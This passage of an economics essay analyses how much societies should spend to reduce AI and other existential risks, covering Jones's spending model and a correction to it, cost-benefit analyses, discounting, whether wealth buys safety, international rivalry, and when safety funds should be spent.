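| Counting one future generation as well | 29.5% | 0.56% | $38 million |

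η has little influence on these results. Lowering it from 2 to 1 raises the main estimate only to about 18 percent.

Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The initial risk varied between 0 and 2 percent, the share of it that spending could remove between 0 and 100 percent, the value of life between $5 million and $15 million, and the time until the catastrophe between 5 and 20 years. Spending a full year's output would remove between 0 and 99 percent of the removable risk. The simulations still placed no weight on future generations, and the best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of output a year. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent.

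The zeros come from simulations in which the risk is small, money does little to reduce it, or both. Even the first dollar then prevents too little risk to be worth its cost. In Jones's approximation, spending nothing is best when

ξ · T · W < 1,

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's output would remove, and W is what people would pay to remove all of that risk, in years of output. In the main estimate, ξ is 0.5, T is 10 and W is 0.6, so the product is 3. If money were only a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6, and it would be best to spend nothing. The same is true if the initial risk were 0.1 percent.

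### A problem with the estimates

The percentages in the table are too high given the value Jones himself puts on a life. Spending 15.8 percent of output for ten years costs each person about $88,000 and lowers their risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. In every row of the table, preventing a death costs well over $10 million.

The error is that the March 2025 version of the model subtracts the lost wellbeing for only one year, although people make the sacrifice in all ten. Counting all ten years removes the factor T from the condition above. The product for the main estimate then falls from 3 to 0.3 (or 0.42 without the approximation), so with a 1 percent risk it is best to spend nothing. Most of the simulations with an initial risk below 2 percent would also give zero.

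The corrected model still supports spending a lot to reduce the risk if the risk is higher. For a catastrophe in ten years, Jones's spending percentages apply to risks ten times as large as those he pairs them with. With his other assumptions unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk is above about 2.4 percent. The best share of output to spend is 8.3 percent when the risk is 5 percent, and 15.8 percent when it is 10 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question.

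Safety spending could also be worthwhile at a risk of 1 percent if it worked better than Jones assumes. Spending a year's output would have to remove more than about 80 percent of the removable risk, instead of half. Nobody is proposing to spend that much, however, and the first billions might do far more good per dollar than later trillions because they could pay for the most promising research and tests. Jones's formula allows for only mildly diminishing returns, since the first 1 percent of a year's output removes less than 1 percent of the removable risk.

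Jones's published chapter concludes that spending at least 1 percent of output a year on reducing AI risk can be justified in most of the cases he considers. In an article from his business school (Stanford GSB, 2026), he said that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". This weaker claim is easier to defend, because Shulman and Thornley put spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year when they wrote, or less than 0.0005 percent of American output.

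### How effective is safety spending?

Nobody knows how much risk a dollar of safety spending removes. In his conference slides, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari put two question marks beside Jones's figure of 0.01 for effectiveness. He pointed out that in the pandemic, people could see who was dying and knew roughly what the precautions cost. The danger from AI is more speculative, and it is less clear what the money should buy.

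*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models safety research and AI development as competing for the same computing power, and treats the productivity of safety research as unknown. Safety research can be worth funding despite this uncertainty. A programme with a one-in-ten chance of being worth fifty times its cost, and otherwise worth nothing, is worth five times its cost on average. But money spent at random would not have that chance, so somebody has to identify programmes that could plausibly work.

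Lashkari also questioned whether we can separate safety spending from decisions about how fast to develop AI. Most of the safety measures he looked at would affect development too, so we have to count against them any benefits of AI that they would delay or prevent. AI investment was then about 1 percent of American output, which makes it hard to imagine what a safety budget of 15.8 percent would pay for.

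The size of the risk is also disputed. Lashkari listed several biases that could affect surveys of AI researchers, such as sensitivity to question wording, and quoted critics who think the best-known survey was designed from the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticizes work like Jones's for assuming that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would harm people. Someone who doubts this assumption would use a lower initial risk, and in the corrected model, whether to spend anything depends on whether that risk is 1 percent or 5 percent.

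Lashkari suggested that people who dislike unknown probabilities might plan for the worst plausible case. If they are unsure only about the size of the risk, this favours spending more to reduce it. But if they are unsure whether the spending works, the worst case is that it achieves nothing, so they would keep the money.

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts that society should invest significantly in safety but notes that Jones does not say who would pay. She considers national governments acting for their own citizens. Each would have a reason to leave the cost to others, because if one country prevents human extinction, people everywhere survive.

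### An ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley make a similar argument with the methods American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They consider nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people. Using Ord's estimates of 5, 3 and 10 percent over a century, they get a combined risk of at least 17 percent, or about 1.85 percent per decade if spread evenly. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's population, an American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one during the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

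They propose measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. Most of the money would go to pandemic protection, such as better protective equipment, prototype vaccines and a system for detecting new pathogens in wastewater. AI safety research and governance would get up to $10 billion.

Shulman and Thornley assume that these measures would lower the chance of a catastrophe in the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They offer no detailed evidence for the figure but consider it a low bar, since the measures would need to prevent a catastrophe in only one out of a thousand possible versions of the decade. In a population of 330 million, that reduction would save an average of 181,500 American lives. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. If the whole benefit comes after ten years and is discounted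 at 7 percent a year, it is still worth $646 billion, of which $517 billion goes to Americans already alive.

Shulman and Thornley consider it more realistic to assume a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 percent. Under these assumptions, the benefits are over twenty times the cost.

Discounting the $1.27 trillion at 1 percent, the rate of pure time preference, gives about $1.15 trillion. An official who expected explosive growth could easily get the opposite answer by using the Ramsey rate of 21 percent, which gives $156 billion, much less than the cost. That calculation repeats the mistake of valuing later lives at today's price and then discounting them like consumption.

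Shulman and Thornley are far more optimistic than Jones about how much spending can reduce the risk. The $400 billion is about 1.4 percent of a year's American output, and in Jones's main estimate that much money would lower the risk by only 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of what Shulman and Thornley assume. Part of the gap may exist because the estimates cover different kinds of risk, and we know more about stopping a pandemic than about controlling a very capable AI.

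Assessed separately, the $10 billion for AI is worth spending for the benefits to Americans alone if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by more than about 1 in 65,000, at $7 million per life saved and a 7 percent discount rate. If AI has even a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in the next decade, the spending would need to remove about a six-hundredth of that risk. A reduction that large seems quite likely if competent people spend the money, though there is no direct evidence.

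Some projects are worthwhile only if countries share the cost. Shulman and Thornley describe a measure that would cost $1 trillion and lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, it would be worth only $646 billion to Americans, so the United States should not pay for it alone, but a group of countries should.

### The limits of arguing from future generations

Longtermists, who are especially concerned with the distant future, often make a different argument for safety spending. Extinction would prevent an enormous number of future people from living, so even a tiny reduction in the risk could justify almost any expense. Shulman and Thornley think this argument goes too far. Governments that acted on it could end up cutting pensions and medical care to pay for remote underground colonies, or paying researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies.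 Most citizens would not accept such sacrifices, so a democratic government could not sustain the policy.

They also think governments would gain little safety by going beyond what ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports, because it already justifies the most effective measures and further measures have less risk left to reduce. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10 percent chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer research could halve the first chance, and early detection could halve the second. Either measure alone lowers the total risk by half a percentage point, but once one is in place, adding the other lowers it by only a quarter of a point.

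A few projects, such as refuges where a small group could survive and rebuild, would do little for most people alive today. Shulman and Thornley would fund these according to what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, the budget would be $1.65 billion a year.

Counting only the benefits to living people also limits how much they should pay to reduce the risk. A person who values her life at $10 million should pay at most $10,000 to lower her risk of death by 0.1 percentage points, and explosive growth alone does little to raise that limit when η is 2.

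### Extinction risk in the discount rate

A risk of extinction is also a reason to discount the future, which is why Chow, Halperin and Mazlish added its yearly probability to the Ramsey discount rate when they modelled interest rates. A constant risk of 3 percent a year lowers the present value of a payment due in twenty years by 45 percent, so people who expect extinction have less reason to invest.

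Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, compare the risk of human extinction with the ordinary risk of dying. Suppose that each year a person has a 1 percent chance of dying and humanity has a separate 1 percent chance of extinction. Someone who cares only about herself treats the two risks alike and discounts the future at about 2 percent a year. Someone who cares equally about her descendants discounts at only 1 percent if births replace deaths, because her children can enjoy what she doesn't live to consume. Extinction would kill her descendants too, so that risk stays in her discount rate however much she cares about them.

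Growiec and Prettner derive their paradox from this. When people realise that extinction is more likely than they thought, they become more impatient and less willing to invest in anything, including measures to prevent extinction. Growiec and Prettner suggest that this helps explain why societies spend so little on such measures. Their argument is theoretical, and they present no evidence that people who fear extinction more are less willing to pay to avoid it.

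The paradox is partly true when the danger never ends, because a greater danger makes small reductions in risk less valuable, although it makes eliminating the risk more valuable. Suppose every year of human survival is equally good and δ is 1 percent. If the risk of extinction is also 1 percent a year, permanently lowering it by 0.1 percentage points adds the equivalent of 2.6 good years. If the risk is 5 percent, the same reduction adds only 0.3 years, because something else will probably kill everyone soon anyway. Eliminating the risk adds 50 years in the first case and 83 in the second.

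If the danger comes only once, as in Jones's model, a larger risk is a reason to spend more on reducing it. Removing half of a 10 percent risk saves ten times as many lives, on average, as removing half of a 1 percent risk, and surviving is worth just as much in both cases.

The paradox misleads us if we treat the risk as fixed while deciding whether to reduce it. Suppose there is a 5 percent yearly risk of extinction for ten years and none afterwards, which gives a 61 percent chance of survival. A project that removed the risk would raise this to 100 percent, so its benefit would be 39 percent of the value of everything after those ten years. Discounting this benefit for the chance of extinction would mean multiplying it by 0.61, which leaves only 24 percent. This would be a mistake, because it would count the risk as a reason against removing it. Similarly, a patient with a dangerous illness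 may sensibly stop paying into her pension, but she has more reason than before to pay for treatment.

Growiec and Prettner recognise this exception. People who believe that a measure will lower the risk can approve it and lower their estimate of the risk at the same time. Since safety spending is meant to lower the risk, the exception covers every safety project that anybody has good reason to fund. Since the 1970s, economists have also built models in which the chance of an environmental catastrophe depends on what people do.

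Risks that a project cannot change still belong in the discount rate. If each year carries a 1 percent chance that a nuclear war or an asteroid kills everyone, preventing an AI catastrophe ten years from now is worth about 10 percent less.

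## Whether richer societies spend more on safety

A poor family may drive an old car without airbags because it can't afford a safer one, while richer families usually buy the safer car. *The Risks of Stagnation*, published in Works in Progress, argues that people will likewise invest more in preventing existential catastrophes as they grow richer.

If people want more safety as they get richer, perhaps we could leave safety to our descendants, who will have more money to pay for it. This would work only if rich societies actually use their wealth to become safer, and only if the danger doesn't arrive before they are rich.

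### Buying more years of life

A third car adds much less to a person's life than the first one did, but another year of life can be as good as the year before. Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, use this difference to explain why Americans spend a growing share of their income on health. In their simplest model, people divide their income between health and everything else, and their lifetime wellbeing is the number of years they live multiplied by the wellbeing of each year. The best share to spend on health, s, satisfies

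s / (1 − s) = e · v.

Here e is the percentage by which life expectancy rises when health spending rises by one percent. As before, v is the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption, which is about 6 for the average American. When η is 1 or more, v rises as people get richer, so they should spend a larger share on health.

The table uses an e of 0.03, which makes the best share today about 15 percent.

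| η | Best share today | If other consumption doubles | If other consumption rises 7.4-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15% | 13% | 9% |
| 1 | 15% | 17% | 19% |
| 1.5 | 15% | 22% | 37% |
| 2 | 15% | 28% | 60% |

The prediction therefore depends heavily on η. It also assumes that e stays constant, although medicine may run out of cheap ways to lengthen life. Hall and Jones estimate that one percent more health spending lowers the death rate from illness by about 0.25 to 0.4 percent for the very young and the middle-aged, but by only 0.04 percent for the oldest people. In their full model, these diminishing returns make the best share of income to spend on health fall slowly when η is 1.01, even though η is above one.

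The share of American spending that went to health rose from 5.2 percent in 1950 to 15.4 percent in 2000. Hall and Jones estimate that over the same period, the inflation-adjusted cost of saving one more life among people in their early forties rose twelvefold, from $160,000 to $1.9 million, while income per person only tripled. They assume that better medical technology and higher spending caused two thirds of the fall in deaths from illness.

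Hall and Jones project that the best share to spend on health will exceed 30 percent by 2050 in most versions of their model, with a range from 23 to 45 percent. This is what people *should* spend if the model is right, not a forecast of what they will spend. The past increase in the share is only partial evidence that wealth makes people value life more, because American health insurance encourages people to use expensive treatments. But in a research summary also called *Life and Growth*, Jones reports that the share has risen in every OECD country with data since 1960, and those countries pay for health care in very different ways.

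Within the United States, however, people with higher incomes spend a smaller share of their income on health. Hall and Jones suspect that insurance hides a tendency for this share to rise with income, since insured people can get much the same treatment whatever they earn. Low estimates of how fast the value of a statistical life rises with income also cast doubt on whether richer people devote a larger share of their income to safety.

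### When a society should stop taking risks

Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, asks whether a society should slow its growth for the sake of safety. A 2013 draft of the paper begins with a model that Jones compares to Russian roulette. Each generation decides whether to do research. Research usually raises consumption by a share g, but with a small probability π it kills everyone in that generation. Research is worthwhile if, approximately,

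g > v · π / (1 − π).

Suppose research would raise consumption by 2 percent. If v is 6, people today should accept up to about a 1 in 300 risk of death. If η is 2 and people become 7.4 times richer, v rises to about 51, and they should accept a risk of no more than 1 in 2,500.

If the risk is always 1 in 1,000 and η is 2, society should therefore stop doing research when people are about three times as rich as today. With η at 1, it should stop only when they are about a million times as rich. With η at 0.5, v falls as people get richer, so research should continue forever. These results don't depend on concern for future generations, because each generation in the model cares only about itself.

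Stopping all research would be a mistake if some of it saved lives. In Jones's fuller model, scientists can work on ideas that raise consumption or ideas that prevent deaths, such as vaccines and better brakes. As people get richer, more scientists should move to preventing deaths. Consumption growth might then slow, for example from 4 percent a year to 1 percent, but never stop.

### A danger that rises and then falls

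Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply similar reasoning to the risk of extinction. In their model, technology determines how much a society *could* consume, A, which grows at the rate g. Society consumes a share x of this and gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning profitable but dangerous technologies. The yearly chance of an existential catastrophe is

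h = h₀ · A^α · x^β,

where h₀, α and β are positive constants. Better technology raises the risk and safety effort lowers it. Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles what a society can produce and people consume all of it, the risk doubles. If they keep their old consumption and spend the whole increase on safety, the risk halves.

A planner chooses x each year to maximize expected wellbeing, discounting later years. While people are poor, an extra unit of consumption is so valuable that the planner gives up nothing for safety, and the risk rises with technology. Later, extra consumption matters less and there is a better future to protect, so the planner starts to cut x. If η is above 1, the risk then falls towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve economists use for pollution.

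A falling yearly risk doesn't guarantee a chance of long-term survival. If X is the sum of all future yearly risks, the probability of surviving them all is e^(−X), which is above zero only if X is finite. In the model, this requires three things:

- β must be greater than α, so that people can lower the risk without consuming less than before;
- η must be greater than 1;
- technology must keep improving fast enough.

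The second condition comes from comparing the value of one percent more consumption with the value of the future. One percent more consumption adds wellbeing in proportion to C^(1−η), where C is consumption. When η is above 1, this gain shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, while the value of the future approaches a fixed ceiling, so the planner accepts less and less risk for extra consumption. When η is below 1, the two values grow together, so the planner accepts some constant yearly risk forever. When η is exactly 1, the yearly risk falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of years passed. That is too slow, because the sum of the yearly risks still grows without limit.

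Under the third condition, stopping technological progress is fatal in the long run if the world already contains some danger. At a constant risk of 0.1 percent a year, humanity has a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand years and almost no chance of surviving ten thousand.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which η is 1.5 and growth is 2 percent. In this example, the risk is about 0.1 percent a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving in the long run. If technology suddenly jumped ten years ahead, this chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points, because people would skip ten dangerous years.

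The yearly risk eventually falls, but slowly. With the same α, β and η, its long-run decline is 0.4 percent a year if technology grows at 2 percent, and 2 percent a year if technology grows at 10 percent. Even at the faster rate, risk takes 35 years to halve. Consumption in that case grows at only 4 percent a year, because society puts most of its new wealth into safety. With δ at 1 percent, the Ramsey rate is then 7 percent, instead of the 16 percent it would be if consumption also grew at 10 percent. So if our descendants bought as much safety as the model recommends, they would gain more from extra consumption than their total wealth suggests.

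### When faster growth raises the risk

The case for growth in the 2024 model rests partly on the assumption that danger comes from the technologies that exist at a given time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this state risk. Under this assumption, a society that moves through a dangerous period twice as fast spends half as long in it. The danger may instead come from developing and introducing new technologies, which they call transition risk.

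Suppose the yearly transition risk is proportional to the speed of development raised to the power ζ. If development goes twice as fast, the yearly risk is 2^ζ times as high but lasts half as long, so the total risk is 2^(ζ−1) times as high. If ζ is 1, as in Jones's Russian roulette, speed doesn't change the total risk. If ζ is 1.5, doubling the speed raises it by 41 percent. ζ could be above 1 if engineers who had to release ten systems in a year tested each one less carefully.

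A planner who responds to the higher yearly risk by spending more on safety can raise the threshold for ζ. Once safety spending has begun, a brief acceleration raises total risk only if

ζ > 1 + β / (η − 1).

With β at 2 and η at 1.5, the threshold is 5. But this generous result depends on one safety measure protecting against many experiments at once. Testing wastewater for new viruses protects against accidents at every laboratory in the area, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out this limitation and don't claim to have settled how growth affects transition risk.

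State risk and transition risk can exist together. Suppose that, at 2 percent growth, a dangerous stretch of development carries a state risk of 20 percent and a transition risk of 1 percent. If ζ is 2 and safety policy doesn't change, faster growth lowers the state risk and raises the transition risk in proportion. The total risk is about 9 percent at 9 percent growth, the safest rate in this example, and about 16 percent at 30 percent growth. In a revision of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest growth rate is typically positive and could easily be high. *Strategy* (2026), from the business blog 2PM, takes this as a reason for companies and countries to speed up in general. The example shows that this goes too far, because growth above the safest rate raises the total risk.

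Faster growth can also raise risk when safety depends on something that growth doesn't speed up. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, danger increases with technology while separate safety tools improve on a fixed schedule. Humanity may survive if technology improves slowly enough for the tools to keep ahead of it, but if technology improves quickly enough, the tools come too late and a catastrophe becomes certain.

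In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, a reader raised two arguments for slower growth. Wei Dai had argued that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and receives less effort, so it needs more time. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that more people and computers speed up work on unsafe AI more than work on safe AI. If either is right, a boom that doubled the resources for both kinds of work could still leave work on safe AI further behind.

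### What rich countries have bought

Rich countries have become much safer in many everyday ways. Workplace deaths per worker have fallen over the last century, and road deaths per mile driven have fallen too. The air in most American and European cities is cleaner than in 1970, although people there produce and consume far more. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) concludes that models in which societies come to value safety over growth seem consistent with the data.

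But wealth explains only part of this. Some dangerous jobs disappeared because machines took them over or factories moved to poorer countries. Better hospitals save crash victims who would once have died. Americans are richer on average than people in Britain or Sweden, but several times as likely to die on the road. Governments with similar budgets can make very different choices about speed limits and street design.

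Progress has been slower against dangers that cross borders. A country gets most of the benefit from cleaning up its own smoke, but it shares the benefit of cutting carbon dioxide emissions with the whole world. Global emissions kept rising for decades after the air in rich cities began to improve.

Budgets for preventing human extinction are smaller still. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that, as of 2020, the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk, or roughly a millionth of world output. They think this greatly understates the effort, because it leaves out the cost of obeying safety regulations and work that also prevents smaller disasters. They also note that 300 years ago hardly anyone imagined that humans could cause their own extinction, so even this share is an increase.

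Shulman and Thornley put spending on AI safety at less than $100 million a year. It has probably grown since then, but *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), as revised in April 2026, still describes global safety efforts as insufficient for the size of the risk.

If the right share of world output to spend on reducing existential risk were 1 percent, growth alone would leave spending far too low. With η at 2, twenty years of growth at 10 percent would make a year of life worth about eight times as much relative to consumption. If the share spent on reducing existential risk rose in proportion, it would go from about a millionth to about a hundred-thousandth, or 0.001 percent, which is still a thousandth of the right share.

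Shulman and Thornley calculate that people should already spend much more on safety at their present incomes, so poverty is not the main reason today's budgets are small. The failure that stops people from spending more now could continue when they are rich.

### Shared benefits and rival countries

Someone who pays for heart surgery gets nearly all of the benefit herself, whereas someone who pays to prevent human extinction shares the benefit with eight billion people. Suppose a programme costs $10 billion and lowers everyone's risk of death by 1 in 10,000. An American who values her life at $10 million gains $1,000 from the whole programme. Americans as a group therefore gain far more than the programme costs and should be willing to fund it.

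But if she contributes $1,000 herself, she pays for only a ten-millionth of the programme, which lowers her own risk by 1 in 100 billion. That reduction is worth a hundredth of a cent to her. After twenty years of growth at 10 percent, with η at 2, it would be worth about 0.6 cents. She would then pay far more to reduce her risk of death, but she would still have no selfish reason to contribute $1,000.

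Taxes solve this problem within a country but, as Chevalier noted, not between countries. Health spending is therefore weak evidence that rich societies will protect themselves from extinction, even though the same theory predicts both.

Countries with different incomes may also disagree about which risks are worth taking. Jones observes that people with low consumption have more to gain from growth and should be more willing to risk their lives for it. With η at 2, the average American would accept a risk of up to about 1.6 percent in return for 10 percent more consumption for life, while somebody with half the consumption would accept nearly 4 percent. If AI development carried a 3 percent risk, the richer country would want to stop and the poorer one would want to continue, even though a catastrophe would kill people in both.

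Rivalry can lead even very rich countries to take such risks. In the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter named Carl objected that countries, however much they consume, may build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. Suppose two rivals are developing powerful AI, and one considers pausing. A pause would lower the chance of extinction from 10 to 8 percent, but raise that country's chance of being conquered from 10 to 30 percent. If life under the conqueror would be a quarter worse, the added risk of conquest is as bad for that country as a rise of about 5 percentage points in the chance of extinction, while the pause lowers that chance by only 2.

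Becoming richer wouldn't change this comparison much, because richer people have more to lose from both extinction and conquest. An agreement between the two countries to pause could change it, because the chance of extinction might fall to 2 percent without either country becoming more likely to conquer the other.

Currie (2026) models such competition in the draft *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* and finds a more hopeful result when countries or companies race only to increase consumption. They eventually stop racing once they are rich enough, but they often spend less on safety than would be best for everyone. The outcome improves when the competitors trust one another, or when one of them is far enough ahead to be careful. The finding that they eventually stop depends on a race for consumption, so it offers little reassurance about a race for military power.

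### When income doubles every few years

The United States took fifty years to raise health's share of its spending from 5 to 15 percent, while incomes roughly tripled. At 10 percent growth, incomes would triple in 11 years, and at 30 percent in less than four. Training new doctors takes about that long, as does passing a major law and bringing it into force.

Official values of a year of life would soon be out of date. Suppose a government sets the value correctly and then leaves it unchanged for ten years. With growth of 2 percent and η at 2, the figure would then be about two thirds of what it should be. With growth of 10 percent, it would be about an eighth. An agency using the old figure would reject many safety measures that people would be willing to pay for.

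A sudden demand for safety can also produce bad rules. Works in Progress' *Anti-Growth Safetyism* criticizes the American requirement that nuclear plants keep radiation as low as reasonably achievable. Whenever technology makes a plant cheaper to run, the plant may have to spend the savings on reducing radiation further. The article also blames slow approval of Covid vaccines for perhaps a few hundred thousand deaths. It is an opinion piece, and the number of deaths is uncertain. But it identifies a real problem with using wealth to predict safety, because a society can give up a lot of consumption in the name of safety without becoming much safer.

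Institutions might also adapt faster in such a boom. AI systems could help inspectors find faults or draft regulations in days instead of months. Governments can already move quickly in an emergency, as they did in early 2020. But the deaths from Covid were visible, as Lashkari noted, and governments could correct their early mistakes as they learned more about the virus. To prevent an existential catastrophe, governments might have to act just as quickly before anyone has died.

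## Safety that must be bought before the wealth arrives

If the technology that makes people rich could also kill them, they cannot use the new wealth to pay for protection against it, because they will have the wealth only if they have already survived the danger. So even if rich societies choose to buy far more safety than poor ones, their money may come too late to reduce this risk.

### Before and after the transition

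Suppose history has two periods, separated by the arrival of AI powerful enough to cause either explosive growth or human extinction. In the first period people have an income of y₁ and spend x₁ of it on safety. The transition then kills everyone with probability p(x₁). If they survive, they have a much larger income, y₂, and can spend x₂ of it on safety. Their expected wellbeing is

u(y₁ − x₁) + (1 − p(x₁)) · β · u(y₂ − x₂),

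where β discounts wellbeing in the second period. Spending in that period lowers consumption without changing p, so the best x₂ is zero. As in Jones's model, people should raise x₁ until the last unit costs them as much wellbeing as it can be expected to save. A larger y₂ makes survival somewhat more valuable, but it does not pay for any of the protection.

Suppose a programme costs $400 per person and lowers the chance of extinction from 5 to 4.9 percent. If a life is valued at $10 million, this reduction is worth $10,000 to each person. After the transition, when people are 7.4 times richer, losing $400 would hurt them only as much as losing about $7 hurts now, but paying then would be too late for the programme to protect anybody.

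Some safety spending can wait until after the transition. If a new kind of weapon appears twenty years later, the survivors can pay for protection against it out of y₂, at a much smaller sacrifice.

### A test for waiting

A foundation or government that has already decided to spend money on safety still has to decide when. It could invest the money first and spend a larger sum later. Waiting t years is better than spending now if

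e^(ρt) · S(t) · k(t) > 1.

Here ρ is the return on capital, and S(t) is the chance that the world survives until year t. The last factor, k(t), is how much good a dollar does in year t, if the world survives until then, relative to how much it does now. The Ramsey rate does not appear because the money goes to safety whether it is spent now or later, so there is no choice between safety and consumption.

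Asteroids are a good case for waiting. The chance that a very large one hits the Earth in any ten years is tiny, and the danger will be much the same afterwards. Suppose a fund earns 25 percent a year, there is a 10 percent chance that some other catastrophe ends the world within ten years, and we count the benefits of protection over the next fifty years. The fund grows 12.2-fold in ten years. A dollar spent then protects people for forty years instead of fifty, so k is about 0.8. The product is

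12.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 9,

so waiting does about nine times as much good. Better technology could raise k further. According to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, none of the known ways to deflect an asteroid would work on one large enough to cause human extinction.

At a return of 25 percent, waiting would probably be the better choice again in year ten under the same test. The case for waiting ends when the fund can pay for nearly complete protection, or when returns fall.

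Now suppose the same fund is for making AI safe, and the transition will happen in ten years. The money again grows 12.2-fold, but k is zero because by then either the danger has passed or everyone is dead. Waiting the full ten years therefore achieves nothing, whatever the return.

The fund could still wait for part of that time. The table shows how effective a later dollar must be, compared with a dollar today, to make up for the delay. It leaves out the small chance of another catastrophe before the transition.

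| Years of waiting | One dollar becomes | Effectiveness needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.65 | 61% |
| 5 | $3.49 | 29% |
| 8 | $7.39 | 14% |
| 9 | $9.49 | 11% |
| 10 or more | at least $12.18 | impossible |

A return of 25 percent is therefore a strong reason to hold money for a while if late spending still works reasonably well.

But nobody knows when the transition will come. Suppose the fund can spend money now or in eight years, and four times as much spending removes twice as much risk. If there is a 20 percent chance that the transition comes within those eight years, the fund should spend only about 1 percent of its money now. If the chance is 50 percent, it should spend 16 percent now. If a later dollar is also only half as effective as a dollar spent now, it should spend 37 percent now.

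More detailed models also disagree. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, tentatively concluded that funders as a group should spend at least 5 percent of their capital each year on reducing risks from AI, and in some cases up to 35 percent. They estimated that funders were spending at most 3 percent. In the simpler model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best spending rate never exceeds 5 percent a year, even when advanced AI comes soon, though its author warns that the model is certainly wrong. The earlier models that Cook and Corlouer review favoured investing first because they gave later benefits nearly full weight. But giving later lives full weight justifies waiting only if the money can still protect them when it is spent.

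### Work that takes years

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Toby Ord, 2014) sets out the main reasons for working early or late. It begins with a reason to wait, which Ord called nearsightedness. Somebody who spends ten years trying to make AI safer may discover that another danger was more important, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought that specific research done decades too early could easily have less than a tenth of the value it would have if done later. If so, k would be above 10, and waiting would be better even if the money earned nothing.

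But some work is more valuable when people do it early. The sooner somebody notices that a research field is heading in the wrong direction, the less effort it wastes. A researcher who learns a useful skill at 25 can use it for longer than one who learns it at 50. Early work can also bring in more people and money, and Ord thought an hour spent recruiting could eventually produce a hundred hours of other work. He estimated that labour spent on this kind of growth, or on finding a better direction, could plausibly do ten times as much good now as later.

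Ord was less sure about what he called serial depth. Builders cannot start the second storey of a skyscraper before they finish the first, and some research likewise has to wait for earlier results. Hiring more people doesn't remove this delay. But he noted that examples from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

In 2014 Ord was planning for human-level AI in 25 to 35 years. His *Broad Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, with an 80 percent range from three years to a hundred. The difficulty of foreseeing distant dangers is a weaker reason to wait when the danger may be twelve years away, and researchers can now study systems much closer to the ones that worry them. Ord originally advised spending the next decade mainly on growth and finding the right direction, then doing more research on specific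 dangers. That decade has passed, so by his own reasoning more direct research is now warranted.

He also warns against waiting until the date becomes clear, because by then only hasty responses may be possible. His examples of work that takes several years to produce results include starting an organisation, training students and founding a field of research. When he first met Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, Dafoe was still trying to create the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners.

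If a project takes six years and the transition is ten years away, the money has to arrive within four years. At 25 percent a year, compounded continuously, a dollar can grow to at most $2.72 by then, instead of $12.18 over the full ten years. Safety standards may take six years because each step depends on the one before. Researchers have to find a test that predicts dangerous behaviour, companies and regulators have to agree on how to use it, and inspectors have to learn how to run it. A larger budget could pay for work on ten possible tests at once, but inspectors still couldn't learn to run a test until researchers had found one.

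Opportunities to influence policy may also disappear. *We need unhobbled donors* (2026) argues that American politicians are forming their positions on AI now, so money that arrives after the elections will have much less influence. It also points out that new researchers need time to learn the field before they can do useful work.

A design can be hard to change after companies have built their products around it. Many current AI systems write out their reasoning in words that people can read, which helps researchers notice bad plans. Summarizing an interview with Ord, the podcast host Robert Wiblin reports Ord's view that research could be extremely harmful if it made AI systems more capable but their reasoning unreadable. If every leading company adopted such a design, each would have to give up some capability to return to readable reasoning. Persuading companies not to adopt it in the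 first place would probably be much easier.

### Leaving the research to AI systems

The best argument for waiting is that AI systems may soon do safety research far more cheaply than people can. Suppose the cost of research falls to a twentieth of its current level over eight years, while a fund earns 25 percent a year, compounded continuously. A dollar held for eight years would buy 148 times as much research as a dollar spent now. Even if most of this research were useless, the fund would do better by waiting, as long as the results came in time.

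In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson suggest that a donor who expects very capable AI could earn 10 to 100 times the original investment. They think the donor should then spend most of the money during the intelligence explosion, the period when AI systems rapidly improve AI. Organisations now struggle to grow because they need to find and train good people, but this problem would disappear if AI systems could do the same work. MacAskill and Davidson think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

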